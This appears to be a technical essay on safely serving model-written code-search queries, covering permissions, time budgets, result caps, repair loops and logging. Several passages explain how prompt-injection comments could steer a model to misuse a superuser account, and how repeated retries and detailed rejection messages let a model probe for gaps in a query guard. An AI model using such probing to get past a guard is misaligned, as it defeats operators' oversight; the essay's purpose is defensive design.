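Running a model's query under a person's permissions is only as safe as those permissions. In Ijaz's sample code, the service connects to the database as `postgres`, which is by convention the name of PostgreSQL's superuser. That account can use `COPY TO` to start a program even when the connection is read-only. An analyst with the account would probably never think to do this, but someone who plants a comment for the model to read might.

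codebadger's early tools were also more generous than a shared service could afford. A caller could build a graph from any folder on the server by giving its path, list everyone's active sessions and the repositories they came from, and shut down every session with a single command. For one researcher on one machine, these are conveniences. In a service with many customers, they would let a model that works for one customer open another's code or interrupt another's audit. The tools for managing sessions don't appear in the later README, but the one that builds a graph still accepts a local path. The company should choose the path itself and leave that field out of what the model can fill in.

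The solution is to reduce permissions for everyone who uses the search path and have analysts who sometimes need to change data do so through a different account. The model's permissions should also depend on whose question it is answering. The company's analysts may need to search every customer's repository, but a model that answers one customer's question should have only that customer's permissions.

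### When one user sends a thousand queries

A model can put far more load on the engine than a person under the same per-query limit, because it can write queries much faster. Suppose each query runs for 29 seconds, just within the 30-second limit. An analyst who writes one every five minutes sends 96 in an eight-hour day, which use 46 minutes of the engine's time. A model can write 1,000 in a morning, which use just over eight hours.

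Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. In their experiment, though, OpenAI's o3 sent an average of only 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, over two attempts at each of 22 tasks that required combining data from two databases. The model was trying to get the complete answer in only about one query in ten. In most of the others, it was looking at what the tables contained or trying out part of a query.

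The total can grow quickly when agents work in parallel. There is good reason to run them that way, because Liu and colleagues found in a separate test that allowing more attempts, in parallel or in sequence, raised the success rate by 14% to 70%. If 50 agents each sent as many queries as o3 did, one question would produce about 630 queries, which would take about five hours at 29 seconds each. Agents now work for longer than o3 did, often in teams, so a busy service should expect more queries.

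Limiting the number of queries penalises agents that make many quick lookups, even if they use little engine time. An agent that makes 200 lookups of half a second each uses 100 seconds of engine time, while one that sends 100 slow queries can use 48 minutes. A cap of 100 queries would stop the first agent halfway and let the second one finish. Agents also use quick lookups to explore unfamiliar data. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes the same habit and argues that databases need to handle thousands of these small queries at once.

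A budget of engine time works better. Suppose the company allows 600 seconds for each customer question. Before each query starts, the service sets its timeout to 30 seconds or the remaining budget, whichever is less. When the query ends, the service subtracts the time it took from the budget. The model with 1,000 slow queries would complete 20 of them in 580 seconds, and the service would stop the next one after 20 seconds, when the budget ran out.

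Queries that run at the same time can together use more time than remains in the budget. If 20 queries start together when only 30 seconds remain, and each is allowed all 30 seconds, they could use ten minutes between them. The service should therefore reserve each query's full time limit before the query starts, then give back whatever time it doesn't use.

The budget should also cover building graphs. codebadger allows 600 seconds for that, so one request to load a new repository can take as long as 20 queries that run to their limit. The budget also has to belong to the customer, not the session. In codebadger's early design, the agent had a tool for opening sessions, so an agent that had used up one session's budget could have opened another. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a principal and define it as the unit of accountability, so the budget should be attached to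 the principal, which here is the customer. The company could add a daily limit for each customer to catch those who ask hundreds of questions.

Budgets limit the total over time, but too many queries could still arrive at once. codebadger's sample configuration in 2025 allowed 100 simultaneous sessions. If each had its own Joern process with a 4 GB heap, they could need 400 GB of memory. *Query Governor*, the documentation for a tool that manages queries to the database DuckDB, gives a much lower default of five queries at a time. Further queries wait in a queue, and when the queue is full, the tool rejects new ones with an error. A queue without a limit would only hide the overload. FalkorDB, a graph database, can also reject queries once too many are waiting, but its default limit is so high that the queue is effectively unlimited.

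Even a short queue can be unfair to whoever joins it last. If the model submitted 1,000 queries of 29 seconds each and the service ran five at a time, they would take 97 minutes. An analyst who joined the end of the same queue would wait all that time for a two-second search. If the service took turns between customers instead, the analyst's search would start as soon as one of the five running queries finished. With staggered start times, that would happen about every six seconds.

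None of this requires special treatment for models. An analyst can also write a loop that sends a thousand queries, and the same limit should stop it.

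## Capping the number of results

A query can finish in two seconds and still return 2,000 candidates, far more than a model can usefully read. The company's service allows 150. But "at most 150 results" could mean a limit on how much code the engine examines, how many matches it keeps, or how many the model sees, and each limit saves something different.

### Examining, keeping and showing

| Cap on | What it saves | What it can lose |
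|---|---|---|
| Files the engine examines | computation, memory and prompt space | every match in the files it skips |
| Matches the engine keeps | memory and prompt space, and computation only if the search stops at the cap | every match after the cap |
| Matches the model sees | prompt space | nothing, if the service saves the rest and the model can ask for it |

A cap on examined files is the only cap sure to reduce the engine's work, but it is also the riskiest, because the search reveals nothing about files the engine never opens. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) describes an agent that looks for the files responsible for a bug, using a memory built from the project's most frequently edited files. In Django, a Python web framework, the 50 most edited files included 39.4% of the buggy ones, and the top 400 included 90.9%. A search that examined only the top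 50 would therefore miss about six in ten buggy files. The accuracy of the agent's five best guesses fell much less, from 81.0% with 400 files in memory to 74.4% with 50, presumably because the agent could also look outside its memory.

A cap on kept matches saves computation only if the engine can stop early. Some engines produce matches one at a time and can stop at the 150th. But a service that ranks or counts its results has to run the whole search, because the engine must find every match before it can pick the best 150 or give a total.

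A cap on what the model sees applies only after the tool has produced its full result. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) gives an example from an agent working on a Django task, where one tool result had 26,684 characters. The software around the model saved the full text but showed the model only 512 characters.

A fixed number of results can also take up very different amounts of space. At ten tokens a line, 150 single lines come to about 1,500 tokens, while 150 methods of 20 lines each come to 30,000. *SpareCodeSearch* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a system that limits tokens instead. It searches for code that may help a model complete a program, and a search can return thousands of snippets. The system ranks them, then applies one token budget to each file and another to the whole prompt. If a file is too large to include whole, the system includes only the matching snippets and merges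 any that overlap.

### A cap that doesn't stop the search

codebadger's method for tracing untrusted data has a cap on the paths it keeps. The algorithm that Lekssays prints works roughly like this, where M is the maximum number of paths:

```
for each source:
    find the data flows that start there
    for each flow that reaches a sink:
        if fewer than M paths are stored:
            store this path
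```

Once the engine has stored M paths, the condition on the fourth line fails every time, but both loops keep running. The engine still traces the flows from every remaining source and throws away what it finds. Lekssays presents the cap as a way to manage computational complexity, but in the printed version it limits only the size of the answer. (The program itself may stop sooner than the printed version does.)

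The order of the sources also determines which paths are kept. GGML has 54 sources and more than 300 sinks, or over 16,000 pairs, and each pair can have several paths. If M were 150 and the first source had 150 paths, the answer would include no paths from the other 53 sources, and an agent could easily conclude that they were safe.

Stopping the search at the M-th path would avoid the wasted work but return the same lopsided results. A quota for each source would fix both problems. Two paths per source would use 108 of the 150 places, and the engine could move on from a source once it had found two. Moving on early requires an engine that produces flows one at a time, because an engine that finds every flow from a source before storing any would still do most of the work.

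### How much a cap loses

Suppose a search has N matches and the cap keeps C of them. If the matches come in random order, each has a C/N chance of being kept, so the expected recall, which is the share of important matches that the cap keeps, is also C/N. With 2,000 matches and a cap of 150, expected recall is 7.5%.

The chance of losing every important match is the number of ways to fill the C places with unimportant matches, divided by the number of ways to fill them with any matches:

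`choose(N − K, C) / choose(N, C)`

For three important matches, this works out as:

`(1850 / 2000) × (1849 / 1999) × (1848 / 1998) ≈ 0.79`

Each fraction is the chance that another important match is among the 1,850 that the cap discards. The model would receive none of the three important matches in 79% of searches, and all three in about one search in 2,400.

| Matches | Cap | Expected recall | Chance of missing all three |
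|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 12% |
| 200 | 150 | 75% | 1.5% |

Doubling the cap helps surprisingly little. Narrowing the query to 200 matches helps enormously, provided the narrower query still finds the three that matter.

### Why file order makes the losses systematic

Engines rarely return matches in random order. A text search often goes through a repository folder by folder, and a graph engine may return nodes in the order it stored them. Suppose the 2,000 matches are spread evenly over 40 files and the engine takes the files alphabetically. The first 150 matches then come from the first three files. If the code that handles web requests is in a folder called `web`, those matches will always miss it, because running the query again returns the same three files.

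Important matches also tend to cluster, since a programmer who makes a mistake once often repeats it nearby. If all three important matches are in one file and the engine searches the files in random order, the expected recall is still 7.5%. But the chance of missing all three rises from 79% to 92.5%, because the capped results come from only three of the 40 files.

An attacker who can add files to the repository could exploit a predictable order by putting 150 harmless calls to `exec` in a folder named `aaa`, so that the dangerous ones never reach the model.

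A random sample makes this harder, and the service can take one without storing every match. It stores the first 150 matches, then keeps each later match, the n-th, with probability 150/n. If it keeps the new match, it drops a stored one at random. Every match therefore has the same chance of being in the final sample. The method saves memory but no computation, because the engine has to finish the search.

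A random sample, unlike the first 150 matches in file order, also supports estimates about the full set. If 30 of the 150 sampled calls use data from a web request, then roughly 400 of the 2,000 probably do.

### Silent cuts, totals and refusals

When a service cuts a long result without notice, the model can easily treat what is left as complete. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, with search tools that mostly return at most five results. The tools' descriptions include this limit. Even so, when a calendar search returned five events, a model treated them as the full list and answered from incomplete data. The best model completed 97.7% of the tasks, but the strongest models still occasionally make this mistake.

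Some tasks were impossible under the cap. To give a job to the person with the fewest tasks, an agent has to see everyone's tasks, so Styles and Miller raised the cap on that one tool to 200. Similarly, in code search, nobody who sees only 150 of 2,000 matches can work out which part of a program makes the most database calls.

A list of five results looks the same whether the search had five matches or 500, so a notice that the list is incomplete should come with the results. If counting every match would take too long, the service can ask the engine for 151 matches and treat the list as incomplete if it gets all 151.

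The wording of the notice may matter as well. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, examined 600 runs by coding agents, which contained 56,164 tool results. The software around the agents had cut 518 of them. In 468 cases, the notice included advice, such as narrowing the search with `grep -n`, and the agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time. After a bare notice, the figure was 44.0%. These were not randomised groups, the second had only 50 cases, and the records don't show whether the agents recovered what they needed. But advice takes only a line of text, so the company might as well include it:

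`Showing 150 of 2,000 matches, from 3 of 40 files. Restrict the search to a folder or add a condition.`

A service can also refuse to show an oversized result at all. SWE-agent, an early agent for fixing bugs, does this. According to Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, its search commands return up to 50 results. If there are more, the agent sees none of them and gets a suggestion to write a more specific query. Yang and colleagues compared this summarised search with two alternatives on 300 bug-fixing tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo:

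| Search interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Summary, with nothing shown above 50 results | 18.0% |
| One result at a time, with commands for next and previous | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |

When the agent saw one result at a time, it tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It did worse than an agent without the search commands. The agent that saw a summary beat the one without search commands by only seven tasks, which could be luck. The test also compared whole interfaces, so it can't isolate the effect of the cap. Models have improved a great deal since 2024 and may now be more selective about what they read.

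Refusing queries with more than 50 matches creates an awkward threshold, since one extra match means the model gets no results. Refusal is reasonable if the query was careless. But if a customer asks for every place where the program launches a process, and there are 60, any single narrower query will miss some of them. The model has to split the search into several queries, and the service can help by including the number of matches in each folder with the refusal.

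### Ranking before the cut

A cap loses less if the service can put the most relevant matches first. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use ColGREP, which ranks pieces of code by how well they fit a description in ordinary language. ColGREP returns ten results by default and at most 25. The model can restrict a search to a folder, a file type or code that matches a regular expression. ColGREP applies these filters before it ranks, so excluded code can't take up any of the ten places.

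A search that caps the number of results before filtering them can lose every match. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) reports this fault in an early version of a system that searches company filings. The index first selected the passages closest to the question, then removed those from other companies. A search for eight passages returned none, although 164 qualified.

Ten results from one search often aren't enough, even with a good ranking. Lasbordes and colleagues calculated that a perfect choice of files from the ten results of a single ColGREP search would give an F1 score of 59.7% on Python tasks and 46.8% on tasks in seven other languages. A trained model with 1.7 billion parameters, which made about two searches per task, reached 67.3% and 53.4%. A tight cap therefore hurts less if the model can search again.

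When Lasbordes and colleagues trained the same model to use `grep` instead, it did slightly worse at finding files, with an F1 score of 63.8% on the Python tasks. But it was much better at finding the exact function, at 25% compared with less than 10% for ColGREP.

In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well search methods could find the files a programmer had edited, given a description of the change. No method scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the right files near the top of the first ten, which is another reason for caution about rankings.

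The wording of a description can change which search method ranks the right file first. For one change to pandas, a data analysis library, a keyword search ranked the right file first, while a search by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) ranked it seventh. With a different description of the same change, the keyword search ranked the file eighth and the embedding search ranked it first. A cap of five results would have removed the file from one method's results each time. Combining the two rankings worked better than using either alone, and nothing Xue and colleagues tried predicted which method would do better on a given query.

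Test files can also push relevant code out of the results. On one set of edited issue descriptions, the embedding search ranked a test file first 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the keyword search. For a security search, the company could reasonably rank test files last.

A CPGQL query has no relevance scores, because a call either matches or doesn't, so the company would have to write its own ranking rule. For the customer's question about process launches, the rule could put calls with a variable argument ahead of calls with a fixed command such as `exec("ls")`, since a visitor can't change a fixed command.

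### Sharing the places between groups

Balancing the results across groups can be simpler than ranking them. Amin noticed that a model writing database queries tends to add its own row limit. If one company has hundreds of subsidiaries, they use up the limit, and the model reports that the other companies have no subsidiaries. codebadger's printed algorithm has the same weakness when one source has many paths.

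Before running the model's query, Amin's system raises the row limit to 2,000. It then keeps at most six rows per company and 48 overall. This matters because the data are uneven, with 275 companies listing one subsidiary each and 62 listing more than 500.

Matches in code can be just as unevenly spread, especially when a program generated some of the code. Suppose one generated file has 1,800 of the 2,000 matches, and 50 ordinary files have four each. A random sample of 150 would contain about 15 matches from the ordinary files. If the service instead takes one match from each file in turn until it has 150, about 147 come from the ordinary files. This raises the chance of keeping an important match in one of those files from 7.5% to about 74%, but keeps only about three of the 1,800 matches in the generated file.

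When the groups are all the same size, balancing doesn't change the expected recall. It still ensures that the model gets at least one result from every file, as long as the number of files doesn't exceed the cap.

Balancing can only use the rows the engine has returned. The largest company in Amin's data has 2,780 subsidiaries, so if its rows came first, they would fill all 2,000 places before the balancing began. Amin's preferred design avoids this by having fixed code look up each company separately. The experiment doesn't show how much the balancing helped, because Amin applied it to both systems that wrote queries.

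The company also has to choose how to group the results. Grouping by file suits a search for calls, but grouping by source would be better for data flows, so that one entry point with many flows can't crowd out the others.

### Estimating the number of matches before parsing

An index can reduce the number of files the engine examines without losing any matches. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) builds one for 52.1 million source files. For each file, the index records small pieces of structure, such as a call to `eval` or a loop with an `await` anywhere inside it.

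To search for a pattern, SWHForest works out which pieces every match must contain. It looks up the list of files for each piece, starting with the rarest, and keeps only the files that appear on all the lists. ast-grep then parses those files to find the real matches. Skipping the other files is safe because a file that lacks a required piece can't contain a match, but a cap on the number of files examined can cause the search to miss matches.

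Pennino and colleagues tested the index on 32 Semgrep rules for Python and JavaScript. It missed no matches, and five rules could be evaluated using the index alone, without reading any source files. For rules with several conditions, the median search read only 0.3% of the collection's bytes.

Pennino and colleagues used simplified versions of the rules that left out exclusions, data-flow tracking and any requirement that two placeholders stand for the same code. The customer's question depends on data flow. The file that reads a web request may not be the one that launches the process, so an index search for files with both calls would miss some real paths.

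For patterns that it does support, the index gives the number of candidate files before anything has to parse them:

| Pattern | Candidate files | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| PHP: a call to `curl_exec` inside a `for` loop | 6,355 | 523 |
| C: a call to `realloc` inside a `for` loop | 25,157 | 5,014 |
| Rust: a call to `transmute` inside an `unsafe` block | 3,321 | 2,959 |

A service could use this number to request a narrower query before parsing. It is only a rough guide, since about one in 12 candidates matched the PHP pattern and nearly nine in ten matched the Rust one.

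A search can be fast and still return far too many results. Java programs use `forName` to load a class by name, and the index took about half a second to find all 149,572 files that call a method of that name. The service would still need to cap the number of results it sends to the model.

### What tests of result limits have found

There is little direct evidence on how large a cap should be. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the cap on each tool result for an agent that searches documents with commands such as `grep`. Out of 100 questions, the agent answered 72 correctly with no cap, 75 with a cap of 50,000 characters and 69 with a cap of 20,000. Differences of three questions could easily be due to chance. The 20,000-character cap reduced the cost per question from 7.2 cents to 5.9. The documents were not code, so the best cap for code search may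 well be different.

*Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) tested a coding agent that could make one search per task. Returning more results improved its success rate, but the gains levelled off above eight. These results were records of past fixes. Eight good examples may be enough to guide an agent, but limiting a list of possible vulnerabilities to eight could leave out an important one.

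An experiment with result limits can also fail because of poor logging. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks and reported the comparison as inconclusive. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody could tell whether any result had reached the smaller cap. The company should record the full size of every result and whether the service truncated it.

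A very tight cap may not even save money. In the runs that Kumar studied, the median tool result was only 118 to 286 tokens long, depending on the agent and model. The number of turns (calls to the model) explained 84% of the variation in cost per run, while the average size of the results explained 4%. That is partly because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns, but each extra turn does make the model process the whole conversation again, usually at a reduced price. Cutting the company's cap from 150 one-line results to 75 would remove about 750 tokens from the conversation, and one extra search for the missing results could easily cost more than those tokens.

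## What happens after a query is rejected

Suppose the model writes the right search for the customer's question about process launches, but adds `#> outFile` at the end to save the results. The service rejects the whole query, including the correct search, because `#>` isn't on the allowlist.

### Four ways to respond

The service could drop the rejected query. This suits systems with many proposals to choose from, such as *SeqMaestro*, which discards the functions its filter rejects. A code-search customer has usually asked only one question, so dropping the query leaves them without an answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes small programs that check answers by matching and counting text. If a program fails to compile, crashes or runs too long, the model can rewrite it up to three times. After that, the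 system discards the program and scores the answer in other ways.

A bare refusal, such as "query refused", reveals very little to an attacker, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. The message doesn't show whether the query has a misspelled step or breaks a rule, so the model may change the wrong part.

If the service returns the reason for the rejection, an honest model can delete `#> outFile` and resubmit the rest of the query. Most of the systems below use this kind of repair loop.

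The last option is a fixed query, like the retrieval function that Wang and colleagues use as a fallback in their drug-information agent. For the customer's question, the fallback could list every call to `exec`. That list doesn't show which calls receive data from a web request, so the service should state which query it ran.

### A repair loop step by step

MoCQ, the system that writes Joern and CodeQL queries in a reduced language, has a simple repair loop. It starts with a known vulnerability and tries to produce a query that finds it. The algorithm that Li and colleagues print works roughly like this:

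```
state = nothing
repeat up to 20 times:
    query = model(vulnerability, description, state)
    error, state = parse and run the query, part by part
    if there is no error:
        keep the query and stop
```

The state is a record of what each part of the query returned. After a failure, the model receives its previous query, the type of error, the details and this record. If MoCQ were working on the customer's question, with a known example to test against, the loop might go like this:

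1. The model leaves out a bracket. The parser reports where parsing failed.
2. The corrected query parses, but it calls `reachedBy`, which Joern doesn't have. MoCQ looks for similar names in its collected documentation and suggests `reachableBy`.
3. The query runs and finds nothing. The state shows that the sink matched a call to `exec`, but the source, which the model wrote as `getParam`, matched nothing.
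4. The model changes the source to `getParameter`. The query finds the example, and the loop stops.

A code-search service can easily copy the first two steps. The third is harder because the service has no known answer to test against, so its loop would normally stop at the first query that runs, even if that query has the wrong meaning. The service can at least report that `getParam` matched no calls, since that only requires counting the matches for each part of the query.

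Every corrected query is a new query, so it has to pass all the guards again. It also uses engine time, and twenty attempts of 30 seconds each would use up the company's whole 600-second budget for a question.

MoCQ wrote a successful query for 123 examples, taking an average of 11.8 attempts for each. For another 48, it used all 20 attempts and failed. Earlier queries already covered the remaining 41. Roughly 40% of its attempts therefore went to examples it never solved.

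### How much feedback helps

Repeated attempts achieve little unless the model receives feedback on what went wrong. In tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MoCQ's success rate fell from 77.4% to 1.4% when Li and colleagues removed the feedback on syntax errors. The rate was 4.7% without feedback on runtime errors and 5.2% without feedback on whether the query found the vulnerability.

A test with newer models better separates the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) had four models write 113 checks for Android Lint, a tool that scans Android apps for mistakes. The models produced a working check for 30% to 65% of the tasks when given five separate attempts without feedback, and for 57% to 85% when given documentation and five calls in a repair loop. Running the loop without documentation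 showed that the loop accounted for most of the gain. The documentation mainly helped the checks compile.

*QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes a CodeQL query for a published vulnerability. A query counts as correct if it flags the code that the fix changed, and no longer flags it after the fix. The agent wrote correct queries for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities (53.4%) in 111 Java projects, compared with 10% for Claude Code alone.

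The 10% comes from samples of only 20 vulnerabilities, so it stands for two successes. More importantly, in the test that removed QLCoder's parts one at a time, "Claude Code alone" already had the feedback loop. It lacked three sources of information:

| Version tested on the same 20 vulnerabilities | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Full QLCoder | 55% |
| Without the language server, which completes names and reports errors as in a code editor | 25% |
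| Without documentation and example queries | 20% |
| Without the syntax trees of the changed code | 25% |
| Feedback loop only | 10% |

The gap between 10% and 55% therefore measures what these tools add to feedback, not the effect of feedback itself. On a different sample of 20 vulnerabilities, all from 2025, 95% of the queries Claude Code wrote alone compiled, but only 10% were correct. QLCoder raised the share of correct queries to 35%.

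*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) tested whether two coding agents could change CodeQL queries to stop them raising a particular false alarm. Without guidance, 33 of 100 attempts compiled. When the agents could follow refinements worked out earlier in the study, 91 compiled, and the success rate at least doubled. Developers of a service should probably give the model good documentation and examples before they put much effort into error messages.

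### Refining queries from their mistakes

A query that passes every guard can still miss vulnerabilities or raise false alarms, and some systems feed those mistakes back too. *ARQ* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves CodeQL's own queries for C and C++. One of these queries, which looks for memory that a program frees twice, missed cases where the two calls to `free` were in separate `if` statements, although both calls could run.

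To find such a gap, ARQ has a model write two nearly identical programs, one that the query is expected to judge correctly and one that it is expected to get wrong. ARQ compiles both with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report memory errors while a program runs. If the sanitizer reports an error that the query missed, the gap is confirmed and the model edits the query. ARQ then tests the new version on every program it has confirmed so far. If the model can't fix all the cases within its budget, ARQ goes back to the old query.

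Wang and colleagues refined 12 queries in this way, with five rounds of up to 25 minutes each. They also tried a version in which the model could check that a query compiled, but couldn't test it on programs or use the sanitizer. The table shows how many real vulnerabilities the queries found in two collections of test programs:

| Queries | Juliet | FormAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeQL | 5,110 | 7,009 |
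| ARQ with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7,957 | 15,406 |
| ARQ with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,489 | 12,805 |
| ARQ with GPT-5.4 | 4,946 | 12,457 |
| No execution, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4,970 | 7,483 |
| No execution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,308 | 3,146 |
| No execution, GPT-5.4 | 546 | 849 |

The largest gain was 119.8%, and at least 98% of the reports were correct in every case. ARQ made the queries worse only with GPT-5.4 on Juliet, by 3.2%. Without execution, five of the six results were worse than those of the original queries, some of them much worse. The models sometimes changed a query to fix a false alarm that did not exist, which removed correct detections. Compiler feedback alone could not catch this because the damaged queries still compiled.

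In *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), a model first revises a vulnerability detector until it finds every known case, then samples the detector's results and removes obvious false alarms. The remaining false alarms are acceptable because a later stage tries to exploit each candidate.

Antiproof found 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, while Semgrep found 17. It is unclear how much of that result comes from refinement, because Shakevsky and colleagues tested the system without several of its other parts but never without refinement. They also studied more than 400 vulnerability reports from the projects they tested, which may have improved the result. The detectors produced 32,705 candidates in that test, far too many for a service that shows a model 150 at a time.

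### Twenty chances to get past the guard

A repair loop also gives an unsafe query more chances. Suppose a malicious comment has led the model to try to write a file, and each unsafe attempt has a 2% chance of passing the guard. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is:

`1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33`

A guard that stops 98% of unsafe attempts lets at least one through about a third of the time if the model can try 20 times. With five attempts the figure is about 10%, and with 100 it is 87%.

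Shakevsky and colleagues note that once a fixed program judges the proofs, finding a proof becomes a search problem. They want that search to succeed when a vulnerability is real, and they designed the judge to withstand guessing. For example, an attack must prove it can read a protected file by returning a random secret the judge has just placed there. A denylist has no such protection, because any query that avoids the listed words will pass.

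Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower than 33%. A deterministic guard gives the same query the same answer every time, so a model that resubmits one forbidden call 20 times still has only a 2% chance of getting it through. Small variations on a blocked call don't help much either.

Feedback from rejections can raise a model's chance of getting past the guard. If there are 50 ways to write a file and the guard misses one, a model that picks at random each time has a 33% chance of finding it in 20 attempts. If the model never repeats an attempt, the chance rises to 40%. If each refusal also lets it rule out half of the remaining ways, perhaps by naming the kind of operation the guard blocked, the model will find the gap in at most six attempts.

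A model can search for gaps in the guard without malicious intent. If a customer asks for a saved file and the guard rejects `#>`, a helpful model may try Java's file functions next. Once any query gets through a gap, the same method works until somebody fixes it.

None of the studies above measured how often a repair loop gets an unsafe query past a guard. The closest evidence is a warning from Fakorede and colleagues that a model that can see its tests may write code for those cases and ignore the general rule. They hid the tests from the model and returned only the diagnostics.

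### What to tell the model

How much the service reveals should depend on the reason for the refusal:

| Problem | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| The query doesn't parse | the position and the parser's message |
| A step or name doesn't exist | similar permitted names, with their documentation |
| The query is too expensive | the estimated cost and the limit |
| The query uses a forbidden operation | one fixed sentence |

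Detailed help with syntax is easy to provide and of little use to an attacker. The CodeQL system by Nazari and colleagues uses the compiler's error message to search the documentation. When a query used a nonexistent type, `ArrayType`, the system fetched the page on method calls and gave it to the model for the next attempt.

For a forbidden operation, the fixed sentence could be:

`This query uses an operation that is not permitted. See the tool description for the permitted steps.`

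The rejection message should have the same wording whether the query tried to write a file, open a network connection or use reflection. The list of permitted steps doesn't need to be secret, since the service would run a query built from them. Naming the forbidden word is riskier, especially with a denylist, because each refusal reveals another entry and makes gaps in the list easier to find.

Misspelled steps and dangerous steps are both missing from the allowlist, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The company can keep a short denylist of dangerous steps for this purpose. If a rejected name is on the denylist, the model gets the fixed sentence. Otherwise, it gets spelling suggestions. If a dangerous step were missing from the denylist, the error message would include too much detail, but the allowlist would still block the query.

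An honest model will find it harder to fix a wrongly rejected query when it gets so little detail. This would be a problem with a filter like Sieve's, which rejected 23% of one model's first attempts at harmless log searches. The engineers should use the log to correct such a filter themselves.

### How many attempts to allow

Five attempts seems a reasonable starting point for ordinary errors. The best model in the Android test reached 85% within five calls. *QuanBench+* (2026) also allowed up to five repairs in its test on programs for quantum computers. On one of its three programming frameworks, most of the gains came in the first few rounds. Only 1.5% of the errors left after repair were syntax errors, while 53.4% were wrong answers, which a model can't fix from a parser's message.

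A time limit is harder to choose from the published data. QLCoder reports that about 97% of runs that finished within 3,000 seconds succeeded, and suggests stopping at that point. But a run stops as soon as it succeeds, so short runs are bound to have a high success rate. The figure doesn't show how many of the longer runs would also have succeeded.

The limit should be much lower for queries that attempt forbidden operations. The company could allow one correction, then end the search and send the question to an analyst. It should count these refusals per customer and repository, because a per-question limit would reset with each new question.

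### Logging refusals

A repair loop can hide a failing guard or model because the customer sees only the final answer. The service should record every attempt, the reason for any refusal, the versions of the model and guard, and how the loop ended. It can then track the share of proposed queries that the guards accept, much as *SeqMaestro* counts failed functions. If that share drops for every customer on the day of a model update, this suggests a problem with the new model, while a drop for only one repository suggests planted instructions.

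Models fail to refine queries for different reasons. In ARQ's test, each model had 60 rounds of refinement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of time in 11 of them and never reported failure, while GPT-5.4 ran out of time in one and reported failure in 15. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that GPT-5.4 tended to give up even when it had confirmed examples to work from. More time might help Claude Sonnet 4.6 but would do little for GPT-5.4.

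The log records a query that gets around a guard as accepted, so the engineers also need to read accepted queries. The best ones to read first are those accepted immediately after a query was refused for a forbidden operation. Most will be legitimate corrections, such as the customer's query without `#> outFile`. If one of them still writes a file, the engineers have found a gap in the guard.

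## What the checks cannot prevent, and how to test them

A query can pass every guard and still give the customer a wrong answer. Suppose the model answers the question about process launches with this:

`cpg.call.code("exec").argument.reachableBy(cpg.call.name("getParameter")).l`

The query's only mistake is using `code` instead of `name`. The step `name` compares a pattern with the name of a call, but `code` compares it with the call's whole text, including its arguments. A real call looks like `runtime.exec(command)`, so the pattern `exec` doesn't match it. The query parses, uses only permitted steps and finishes quickly, but it returns nothing, however many dangerous launches the program has. *LLMxCPG* describes DeepSeek-v3 making the same mistake in a search for calls to `print`.

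### Valid queries that search for the wrong thing

The LLMxCPG system uses two models. One writes a CPGQL query to pick out the risky part of a program, and the other reads that part and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. The query writer is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with extra training on CPGQL, and the training made a huge difference to how many of its queries were valid:

| Model | Valid queries out of 1,278 |
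|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 19 (1.5%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 132 (10.3%) |
| LLMxCPG's query writer | 1,278 (100%) |

Three security experts then read 50 of the trained model's queries to see whether they searched for the right thing. Half came from samples that the second model went on to classify correctly. Of those 25 queries, 19 (76%) matched the intended weakness and returned meaningful paths. The other 25 came from samples that the second model got wrong:

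| What the query did | Queries out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Matched the intended weakness | 7 (28%) |
| Searched for a different type of weakness | 10 (40%) |
| Searched for the right type but missed essential context | 8 (32%) |

The 76% therefore covers only the easier half of the sample. Across all 50 queries, 26 (52%) matched. That figure is probably too low for the system as a whole, because the sample has more failures than normal use would. The system classified 60.2% of samples correctly on one of the two test collections and 72.5% on the other. Weighting the two halves by these rates gives a match rate of roughly 57% to 63%. This estimate is rough because each half has only 25 queries, but it suggests that about four in ten valid queries searched for the wrong thing.

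Other query languages have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues, working on crash data, call such queries "executable-but-wrong". Their example is a request for the counties with the worst crashes, weighted by severity. A query that only counts crashes uses real columns, runs without error and returns a convincing ranking that ignores severity.

### Why an empty result is the most dangerous

Missing a dangerous piece of code is worse than returning a harmless one, because nobody examines the missed code, while a harmless result only wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The danger is greatest when the search returns nothing and the customer takes that to mean "no problem found", because the investigation usually ends there.

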